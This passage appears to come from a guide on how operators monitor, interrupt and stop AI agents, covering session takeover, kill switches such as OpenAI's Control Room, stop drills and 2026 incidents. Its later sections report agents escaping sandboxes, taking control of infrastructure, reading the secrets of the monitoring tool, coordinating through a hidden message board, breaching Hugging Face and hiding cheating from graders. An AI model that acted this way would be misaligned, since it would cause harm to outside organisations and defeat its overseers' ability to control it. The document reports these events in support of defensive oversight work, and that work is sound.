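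New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but interruption counts don't include errors that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The off-switch game suggests that an agent fooled by a doctored invoice may not ask for help at all. The firm should therefore ensure that some requests for help are triggered independently of the model. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Ordinary software can often recognise such changes from the file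 or system involved, but recognising an ambiguous instruction usually takes a model or a person.

Alternatively, a separate monitor can raise the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one the company built after problems with an internal model designed to work for very long periods. Some of the model's steps looked acceptable on their own but led to a result that nobody would have approved. The monitor therefore reads the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

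OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a "small set" of internal environments where the model had previously misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and missed only low-severity cases. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same thing in each replay. OpenAI had also used observed failures to develop the safeguards, so these results are weak evidence of how well they would work on new cases.

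The "low severity" label is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

This monitor still relies on a person to judge each alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. That is sensible, because a user who has dismissed 20 false alarms may well dismiss the next alarm too. A useful alert would show her which restriction the agent is suspected of avoiding and the steps that led to the alarm, rather than just a button to continue.

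### A clean takeover

If the bookkeeper does spot a problem, she may want to finish the job herself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives Operator as an example of an agent that lets users take control of its browser. Feng and colleagues distinguish this from interruption, which only pauses or stops the agent. They add that both depend on how the system handles actions that are in progress or have just finished. A clean takeover has five steps:

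1. **Block the agent's input.** The harness stops passing the model's actions to the desktop, the terminal and any connected tools. It also halts any program the agent is running, or the agent could go on changing records while the bookkeeper believes she is in control.
2. **Settle the action in progress.** The system cancels the action or lets it finish, then reports the result. If the agent has just pressed "submit" and the site hasn't responded, the result is unknown, and the bookkeeper should check the list of payments before pressing it again.
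3. **Give the person control.** Only her mouse and keyboard now work, and the screen makes this clear. The harness stops taking screenshots while she types a password.
4. **Record the changes.** The log shows when she took over and what she changed, under her own name, but leaves out her password.
5. **Let the agent observe the new state.** The harness discards any actions the model chose before the takeover and takes a new screenshot. The bookkeeper also tells the model what she did, because an empty payment form looks the same before a payment as after it.

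The easiest mistake in a takeover is to let the person and the agent type at the same time. Suppose the agent selects the amount field, but the bookkeeper clicks on the payment reference before the agent types. The agent's "1250" goes into the reference, and the amount stays blank. If the agent presses Enter while she is reading a warning, it may accept the warning for her.

A person and an agent who take turns can still interfere with each other if the agent acts on an old screenshot. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its next action, across ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In that time, the bookkeeper could open another supplier's draft in the same window, and the agent would click "save" on the wrong draft.

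*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy from Microsoft Research. Just before a click, the software compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot. If they differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. The researchers designed the check for agents that switch between clicking and other methods, but it reads the live desktop, so it should also detect windows that a person has moved or opened. It probably wouldn't detect a new supplier in the same window, because the arrangement would be unchanged.

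The agent can also select a button or field by its identity, using the information that applications provide for screen readers. The software confirms that the item is still the same one before acting. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between input that the system definitely didn't send and input whose effect is unknown. After a takeover, the agent can safely repeat the first kind if it is still needed, but somebody has to investigate the second.

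### AgentBay

AgentBay, the Alibaba Cloud service that gives each sandbox its own virtual machine, includes human takeover as a basic function. The agent sends commands through a programming interface, while a person sees and controls the same session through a video-like stream, so the person can take over without reopening the website or reconstructing the agent's work.

Piao and colleagues tested this with a browser agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One version of the agent worked alone, and the other could ask a person to take over.

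| Obstacle | Success, agent alone | Success, with takeover | Time the person needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement covering the text | 27% | 97% | 5–8 seconds |
| CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors | 64% | 95% | 15–20 seconds |
| Password entry | Not possible by design | 100% | Not given separately |

These figures may be unreliable. The paper's list of contributions says the evaluation used "hypothetical data", but later sections present the results as measurements. Piao and colleagues also don't report how many attempts the percentages are based on. The tasks made takeover easier, since each obstacle was obvious and the agent could ask for help. The test doesn't show how often a person would step in when the agent enters a wrong amount without any sign of a problem.

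Piao and colleagues also measured the delay between a mouse click and the visible result. It was 117 milliseconds with AgentBay's streaming system and 122 with Microsoft's standard remote-desktop system, which is too small a difference to notice. The more important difference was on a poor connection. With 10% of incoming data packets lost, 16% of frames arrived late during web browsing on AgentBay, against 96% on the standard system. Somebody trying to cancel a payment on a stuttering screen could easily click the wrong thing. But neither measurement shows how quickly the agent stops acting after the person takes over.

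### Taking the mouse is not taking the machine

A takeover gives the bookkeeper control of one session. She cannot control anything outside it unless the firm has also given her the operator's powers.

| Problem | What she can do in the session | What she needs from somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| A draft names the wrong supplier | Correct it | Nothing |
| A script is still running in the background | Close it, if she can find it and has permission | The operator pauses the guest |
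| Another copy of the agent is working in a second desktop | Nothing | The operator stops that copy too |
| An attacker may have the accounting login | Sign out of this browser | An administrator suspends the login and ends its other sessions |
| A payment has already gone to the bank | Request a cancellation, if the site offers one | The bank tries to recall it |

The same division applies to OpenAI's long-running model. With the new monitor, a user can examine a paused session and let it continue. But after the original problems, OpenAI itself paused all internal access to the model. A user who stopped her own session would not have affected anyone else's.

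Even a takeover button that works perfectly can give the bookkeeper too much confidence, because she might correct the payment on her screen while a second copy of the agent prepares the same payment in another session. The interface should show her which other sessions are working on the job and let her call the operator, who can stop the model's output and revoke the agent's access. If neither she nor the operator responds to an alert, the session should stay paused. For the monthly invoices, waiting until morning would rarely cost the firm much.

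## How an operator stops an AI from outside its sandbox

When the bookkeeper calls the IT department about a run that has gone wrong, the person on duty can intervene at several points between the model and the bank. Intervening at any one point leaves something else running, so a good operator usually intervenes at two or three.

### Seven places to stop an agent

| Where the stop acts | Who or what enforces it | What it halts | What may keep running | Does evidence survive? |
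|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The model, if it complies | The agent's next actions | Scripts it has already started | Yes, unless the agent tidies up first |
| The agent's process | The operating system it runs on | The program that carries out the model's actions | Background scripts and scheduled restarts | Files do; the program's memory doesn't |
| The guest | The host | Everything inside the guest | A harness outside it, and other guests | Yes after a pause; no after deletion |
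| Network access | The proxy and outer firewall | New requests to outside systems | Local programs, including any that erase files | At first, but local programs can alter it |
| Credentials | The accounting site | New actions under that login | Other logins, and payments already in the queue | Yes, in the site's records |
| Model output | The model's servers, or a gateway in front of them | Every new decision by the model | Scripts, and actions the model has already chosen | Mostly, but scripts can change files |
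| Electrical power | Whoever controls the machine's supply | Everything on that machine | Copies on other machines | The disk usually does; memory doesn't |

Pausing the guest is probably the most useful single stop for the invoice firm. It freezes the browser and any scripts together and preserves the contents of memory for an investigator, but it has no effect on a second desktop doing the same job. Blocking the model's output can affect every desktop at once, but a script that the agent wrote earlier doesn't need the model and keeps running. An operator who does both covers most of these cases.

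A firm that rents a cloud machine can't cut its power directly, though doing so seems the most certain way to stop an agent. Some cloud services also restart failed virtual machines automatically, so if one server lost power, the agent could restart on another. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, raised the more basic concern that safety software assumes people can cut power to the hardware. He did not claim that they can't, but he wanted chip and data-centre designers to guarantee it, with kill switches built into groups of AI machines.

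### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November 2026, works by blocking model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, and an inference engine is the model as it runs on the company's processors. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

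1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and names an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this identifier to an inference engine.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, then generates the output.
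5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code is still running and may send another request. The engine checks the identifier, finds that the job has lost its permission and refuses.

One job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. Stopping a job by identifier therefore halts all of it without disturbing other researchers' jobs on the same engines.

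OpenAI put the stop in the few centrally managed programs that handle nearly all research inference, rather than in each job's own code, which many teams write and change often. The check therefore still works when an experiment's code is faulty. This design resembles Anderson's reference monitor and has the same weakness, since someone could start an inference engine that skips the check. OpenAI continuously sweeps for such engines, whether someone set them up by accident or on purpose.

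The job's code keeps running after the stop, so a program that the model launched earlier may keep running too. OpenAI relies on other layers of protection to handle such programs, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing among them.

A job can continue to make progress for up to 35 seconds after a stop order. OpenAI attributes this delay to a cache, which stores recent permissions so that Control Room can cope with the traffic. If one job sends an engine 100 requests a second, the engine would have to consult Control Room 3,500 times in 35 seconds without a cache, but might need to do so only once with one. However, an engine that already holds a permission when the stop order arrives can presumably keep answering until that permission expires. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing earlier checks for this reason. OpenAI wants to cut the delay to zero, which would mean either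 checking every request afresh or sending each stop order straight to the engines, with a backup in case a message doesn't arrive.

Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or a malicious actor disables it, the engines deny all requests until it is working again, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. When OpenAI made the announcement, this applied to all research jobs with its most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to other research within days.

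The system doesn't cover ChatGPT or the service OpenAI sells to developers. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI considers its customer-facing infrastructure already more centralised, with its own tools for taking a model offline. The company hasn't said how quickly those tools work.

All the figures for Control Room come from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test and no count of stopped jobs or false alarms. The design is sensible, and 35 seconds is believable for a cache of this kind, but outsiders can't tell how reliably the system works under load or during an attack.

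### Detection, decision and enforcement

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. Before that, somebody or something has to notice the problem and decide to act:

delay = detection + decision + enforcement

Detection lasts from the agent's first harmful action to the alert, decision from the alert to the stop order, and enforcement from the stop order to the agent's last action. The table shows how many actions an agent would take during each of three delays at OpenAI if it acted once every five seconds.

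| Delay | Where it comes from | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | Control Room's maximum enforcement time | 7 |
| 30 minutes | Time for staff to rule out a false alarm | 360 |
| 2.5 hours | Time from alert to manual stop in a September 2026 incident | 1,800 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the company paged its safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

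If both steps took the full time and enforcement took 35 seconds, the agent would have 60 minutes and 35 seconds, enough for 727 actions. Only seven of those would fall within the enforcement period, so eliminating Control Room's delay would matter much less than speeding up the decision. OpenAI can now make the decision faster in some cases, because a monitor can send the stop order itself.

The time it takes to detect a problem is harder to shorten. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring that lets people intervene before an incident escalates. On the company's most advanced training runs, a reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It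 Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If checks are 30 minutes apart and a problem is equally likely to start at any moment between them, the next check comes 15 minutes later on average. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 180 actions in that time. More frequent checks need more computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring already added about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covered.

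Copies multiply all these numbers. Ten agents working on the same job for 35 seconds can take 70 actions between them.

### False alarms

A monitor that can stop jobs by itself saves time, but it will also stop some harmless ones. Suppose it reviews 10,000 sessions, ten of which are dangerous. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 109 alarms, 100 of them false. A second check adds some delay but can prevent many of the needless stops. If it dismisses 95 of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses one real one, 13 alarms remain, eight of them real, and one more dangerous session goes unstopped.

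OpenAI's monitoring works this way. The detectors that use the least compute look for patterns in the model's internal activity, and OpenAI deliberately tolerates some false alarms from them. Reviewers that use more compute then examine everything the detectors flag, along with a random 5% of what they let through. The random sample is a good precaution because the detectors' misses would otherwise go unnoticed. For the most advanced training runs, OpenAI skips these detectors and uses the reviewing model directly.

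How sure the operator needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run, stopping is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a doubtful payment is $450 and a pause takes $20 of staff time, the firm should pause whenever *p* is above 20/470, or about 4%. If the only available stop destroys an afternoon's work worth $300, the threshold rises to 300/750, or 40%. So a firm whose stops are easy to reverse can use them on weak evidence. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's rule that staff must pause unless they can show an alert is false, since a pause in training usually costs far less than a break-in.

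### When the stop system breaks or comes under attack

If a stop system fails closed, everything it controls stops whenever it goes down. If Control Room worked 99.9% of the time, it would still halt OpenAI's research inference for almost nine hours a year. A large laboratory might well accept that, but staff facing a deadline may build a way around the check and forget to remove it. Any emergency bypass should therefore require two people's approval and expire automatically.

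The invoice firm has an easier choice about what should happen when the broker that checks the agent's requests breaks down. If the broker blocks all requests, the agent stops drafting and the bookkeeper loses an afternoon. If it lets them through unchecked, the firm could lose thousands of dollars.

Failing closed protects against an attacker who switches off the stop system. It doesn't help if the attacker leaves the system running and makes it approve everything, or restarts a job that somebody has stopped. An attacker could also use a working stop system to shut down the firm's business. The control plane therefore needs at least as much protection as the payments. The agent's network should have no route to it, and administrators should sign in to it through separate accounts with two-factor authentication.

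It also helps to separate permission to stop the agent from permission to restart it. The bookkeeper, the IT staff and an automated monitor could each pause the invoice run, while only two other named people could resume it. Someone who stole the bookkeeper's login could then delay the run but couldn't restart the agent. Who should have authority to order a stop is partly a legal question.

### CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch

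The invoice firm doesn't run the model, so it can't install anything like Control Room on the model's servers. It can instead send its agents' requests through an AI gateway, a program between the agents and the models they use, and block the requests there.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched a feature of this kind, the AI Kill Switch, on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the feature as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for wider containment of agents. The company goes further in its press release, where it promises that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines and cut off its access to the company network. An authorised administrator triggers the stop, and the product records every action.

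But according to the same release, the software stops an agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", where the endpoint is the computer running the agent. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) also reports that controls for endpoints, cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were unfinished at launch. Subin's *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (2026) adds that the feature cuts the agent off from its models through connected gateways and leaves its code in place.

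The feature can therefore do little about an agent whose requests bypass those gateways. An employee might run an agent on a personal subscription, or use a small model stored on a laptop. The firm can reduce the risk from personal subscriptions by setting its firewall to block every route to an outside model except the gateway. To stop an agent that uses a local model, it needs control over the laptop. Even for an agent that uses the gateway, a stop there doesn't end a script that is already running.

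A person has to decide on each cut-off, so decision time matters here too. If the administrator takes ten minutes to respond, an agent acting every five seconds can take 120 more actions. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga is itself a security vendor, but OpenAI's timing figures support his view.

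### Stopping the invoice run

Suppose the firm that lets its agent pay invoices of up to $500 without approval has set no daily limit. At 2:00 the agent starts on a batch of doctored invoices for $450 each. Each payment takes ten actions of five seconds, so the agent submits one every 50 seconds. At 2:05 the bookkeeper notices an unfamiliar account number and calls the IT department. The person on duty looks at the payments, decides at 2:09 to stop the run, and pauses the guest at 2:10. By then the agent has submitted 12 payments, worth $5,400.

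The pause affects none of them. They are in-flight effects, actions already sent to another system, and the accounting site and the bank will process them whether or not the agent exists. Each needs its own remedy:

- Three payments, worth $1,350, have gone to the bank. The firm has to ask the bank to recall them, and it may not get the money back.
- Eight, worth $3,600, are in the site's queue for the afternoon transfer. Somebody can cancel them before it leaves.
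- One, for $450, has an unknown status, because the guest froze just after the agent pressed "submit". As in a takeover, somebody has to check the site's records first.

Suspending the agent's login won't cancel the payments it has already queued, and may make them harder to cancel if no other login can manage them. The firm needs a separate administrator account that can see and cancel everything the agent submits.

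With that account, a sensible order would be:

1. Freeze outgoing payments on the accounting site and end the agent's sessions there.
2. Pause every guest working on the job, but don't delete any of them.
3. Block the model's output for the job, so that a harness outside the guest can't continue.
4. Cancel the queued payments and call the bank about the others.
5. Copy the paused guests and the logs, then change any password that the agent could have read.
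6. Start again from a clean desktop once somebody has worked out which invoices were genuine.

The payments come first here because the bank's deadline is the most urgent problem. If the agent were attacking other machines or deleting files, the operator should pause the guests first, since a pause gives the programs inside no chance to react. Better still, a single command could carry out the first three steps together, as long as a failure in one didn't delay the others.

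A safe state is one in which the work can sit indefinitely without causing further harm. A list of unpaid drafts is a safe state, but a half-finished batch of payments isn't, because nobody can tell at a glance which suppliers are still unpaid. An agent that prepares all its drafts and then submits them together spends most of its run in a safe state. Some jobs have no safe state by default. An agent moving a customer database between servers may leave both copies incomplete if it stops halfway, so its designers have to build in stopping points.

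Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Databases do this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent changes a supplier's address and payment terms in one transaction and the stop arrives between the two changes, the database discards the first. A transaction covers only one database, so it can't undo a payment made through the bank. The firm can only try to compensate for the payment, for example with a recall or a credit against the next invoice, and this can fail.

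The firm can also make more of the agent's actions reversible. If the accounting site held every payment to a new account number for two hours, all 12 payments would still have been in the queue at 2:10. If the site accepted each invoice number only once, the firm could safely repeat the payment whose status is unknown. Both rules are inexpensive and would help this firm more than a faster stop button.

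### A stop drill

An untested stop may fail for simple reasons, such as an expired password or a second desktop missing from the operator's list. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that copies of an AI system may not be catalogued, and that shutting them all down could take a long time. Even a successful stop may not last. In 2016, Microsoft turned off its Tay chatbot 16 hours after releasing it, because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive messages. A week later, somebody accidentally turned it back on.

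The invoice firm can run its drill on a test copy of the accounting site with imaginary money. It should first decide how quickly the stop has to work. If the firm can tolerate losing $2,250, which is five payments of $450, and each payment takes 50 seconds, the whole delay can be at most 250 seconds. The ten-minute response in the example would be too slow, so the firm would have to detect bad payments automatically or hold them long enough for people to react.

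| Test | Set-up | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | At an unannounced time, the person on duty has to stop the run; later, a colleague tries while that person's login is unavailable | Both succeed within the time limit |
| Background jobs | A harmless script in the guest writes the time to a file every second, and a scheduled task restarts the agent | The entries end within the time limit, and the agent stays off |
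| Copies | A second desktop is doing the same job, but nobody tells the staff | They find it and stop it within the time limit |
| Cooperating agents | A second agent is about to email suppliers using the invoice agent's results | No email goes out after the limit |
| In-flight effects | Some payments are in the queue and one has an unknown status | Staff account for every payment and cancel those they can |
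| Failed control plane | Somebody disconnects the broker or gateway during a run | The agent can't submit anything |
| Evidence | An investigator who didn't take part reviews the copied guest and logs | She can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Restart | The host reboots, and a week passes | Nothing starts until an authorised person allows it |

The firm should measure the results in the test site's records and the suppliers' test inboxes, because a management console may show "stopped" as soon as it sends the order, before the agent has stopped. The test fails if even one payment occurs after the deadline.

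A few successful drills are modest evidence that a stop works reliably. A stop that fails 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing 20 independent drills in a row. Varying the conditions is therefore worthwhile, as is repeating the drill whenever the firm changes the harness, the network rules or the staff on duty.

An ordinary agent also makes the drill too easy, because it doesn't try to keep going. The firm could give a human tester the agent's account and permissions on an isolated test system, and ask him to keep part of the job running after the stop. Even this exercise may not predict how a much more capable AI would behave. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

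## How operators detected and stopped AI agents in the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several organisations had to deal with AI agents that had exceeded their limits while trying to finish a task. These incidents show how long operators took to notice a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. They don't show whether operators could stop an agent that resisted shutdown, because no agent is reported to have tried.

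Most of the cases began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which an AI company or an outside tester measures how well a model can attack computer systems. To measure a model's full ability, testers often switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in public products, so they rely more on the sandbox to prevent harm.

### Warnings before OpenAI's July incident

OpenAI ran its evaluations in containers with no direct internet access. Agents that needed extra software fetched it from a shared internal server, which could reach the internet. Agents misused the server to get online and to leave messages for one another, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

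An internal team noticed some of this in late May, when it saw an agent using the improvised message board and found cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. But the leaders who handled the first security incident in July didn't know about the board or what the agents were doing with it.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of a server. The next day a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

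Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The criticism seems fair, since staff had identified the right evaluation two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and pausing a test causes little disruption. In their defence, an alert about hacking is easy to explain away when the agents have been assigned to hack something.

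Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and brought it down. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that the agents had administrator control. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. They then closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the server. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July.

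Agents were online again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI had rebuilt the server, but the research model behind most of the later activity had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available. The rebuild did not remove anything the model had learned in that time. Before approving the restart, someone needed to ask why the agents had behaved this way, as well as whether the server was working.

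### The intrusion and the stop on 19 July

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, looking for answers to their tests. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected.

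The alert that finally led to a stop concerned OpenAI's own network. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, which was 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the shared server |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, some of them belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents get out of a container and take control of the machine beneath it |
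| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the shared server |
| 17:34 | An agent completes a test that OpenAI had assigned |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |

The first stop came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. An agent that acts every five seconds can take about 4,000 actions in that time. A stop within the first hour or two would probably have prevented most of the events in the table.

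On 20 July, responders found evidence linking the agents to the attack on Hugging Face and informed the company. They blocked all runs of ExploitGym and initially cut off all outgoing network access from research sandboxes.

Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model, including on models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version) from the same family that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

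### Authority, inventory and the control plane

In May and June, people at OpenAI saw the problem, but the evaluation continued. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings and promises clearer rules about when to raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Without such rules, an on-call engineer may reasonably hesitate to halt a colleague's experiment on a weekend. The invoice firm has a smaller version of this problem if the person on duty thinks only the finance director may interrupt a payment run.

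On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in, a checkpoint of a model from the family it was trying to shut down was found still running. OpenAI had not kept track of every version that was running.

Agents also leave things behind that later agents may use to continue their work. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The day before, a different internal model had regained administrator access to the shared server with material that earlier agents had left there. An inventory therefore has to include the accounts, files and scheduled tasks that agents create.

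The most serious failure was that agents reached part of the control plane. They gained administrator access to the cluster of machines that supported the sandboxes, and they read secrets, including some for the tool that was supposed to detect them. Stopping an agent from the host relies on the agent having no power there, which was no longer true of this cluster on 19 July. Responders stopped the runs but then had to rebuild the cluster.

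During training and evaluation, models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI found no case in which this changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

The agents' own restraint was unreliable. One agent held off running code at Hugging Face because it doubted that it had permission, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents recognised the activity as wrong and left, and a few tried to obstruct it, but the rest continued.

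### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. This is a clear improvement on containers, but it wouldn't have been enough in July. On 9 July, two agents took control of a virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly and was blocked by a separate network control, but it got out through the shared server.

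The second change addresses that route by requiring two independent layers of network isolation around such work, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster. The second layer adds little protection if both allow access to the same server, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It removed the shared software server from this research environment.

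OpenAI's rule for the most severe alerts would have required the on-call team on 27 June to pause the evaluation within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false. If an alert of that severity had reached staff at 12:03 on 19 July, the deadline would have passed at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination when nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt all evaluations of one type at once, which Control Room now comes close to doing.

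OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Its monitors check a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but they didn't cover these evaluations in July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had used hindsight to improve the monitors on this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on something new. Paging someone also helps little if that person lets the run continue, as happened in June.

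OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness (the software around the model) and system prompt (its standing instructions) of a public product. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes this drop to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

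If the result holds up, it strongly supports treating safety as a property of the model, harness and environment together. But the remaining risk also depends on how common harmful attempts were before the reduction. If agents attempted something harmful in half of all runs under the test harness, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about five attempts in every 1,000 runs. Testers who want to measure what a model could do for an attacker may have to leave these protections off, so those runs need the strongest isolation.

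The tests also encouraged the behaviour. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A simpler precaution is for the operator to end any run that has made no progress for a set time.

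OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It resumed other research one workload at a time as each met the new requirements, starting with safety work.

### The September run that nobody stopped

A few weeks later, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report and dates the incident to 20 September. A later agency story, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, gives 2 September. 20 September is more likely to be right, because Business Standard's account is detailed and based on OpenAI's report.

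In a test unrelated to hacking, an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. After a trial question succeeded, it sent 18 more, most containing clues from its task.

The safety case for the run depended on two assumptions: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the monitor caught the behaviour, according to The Insider.

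A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. It didn't, and NDTV quotes the company as saying this led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. Someone eventually shut it down by hand.

Acknowledging an alert shows colleagues that somebody has seen it, but doesn't commit anyone to a decision. Expecting an automatic stop may have made this worse, because a reviewer who believes that dangerous runs stop by themselves could assume that if a run is still going, the system has classified it as safe. An alert screen could show whether the system has issued a stop command and whether the model has stopped producing output. It could also name one person who must decide whether to stop the run or let it continue, with the run stopping by default if that person doesn't decide in time.

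By then OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule, but this alert may not have been severe enough for the rule to apply. The delay seems to have done little harm, because the agent was only asking a chatbot for help. But an extra two and a half hours would have helped the agents at Hugging Face, which got from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training rewards already penalised what the agent had done. It also added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. OpenAI had promised overlapping controls of this kind in its August plan, so either it had not yet added them to this environment or they all had the same gap.

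OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident if it took place on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The company also barred internet access during training of its most advanced models.

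Trying to break the sandbox first is a much better basis for a restart than the early July repairs were, but outside confirmation is incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

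### Evaluations left online by mistake

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and then gained access to an outside organisation's real systems.

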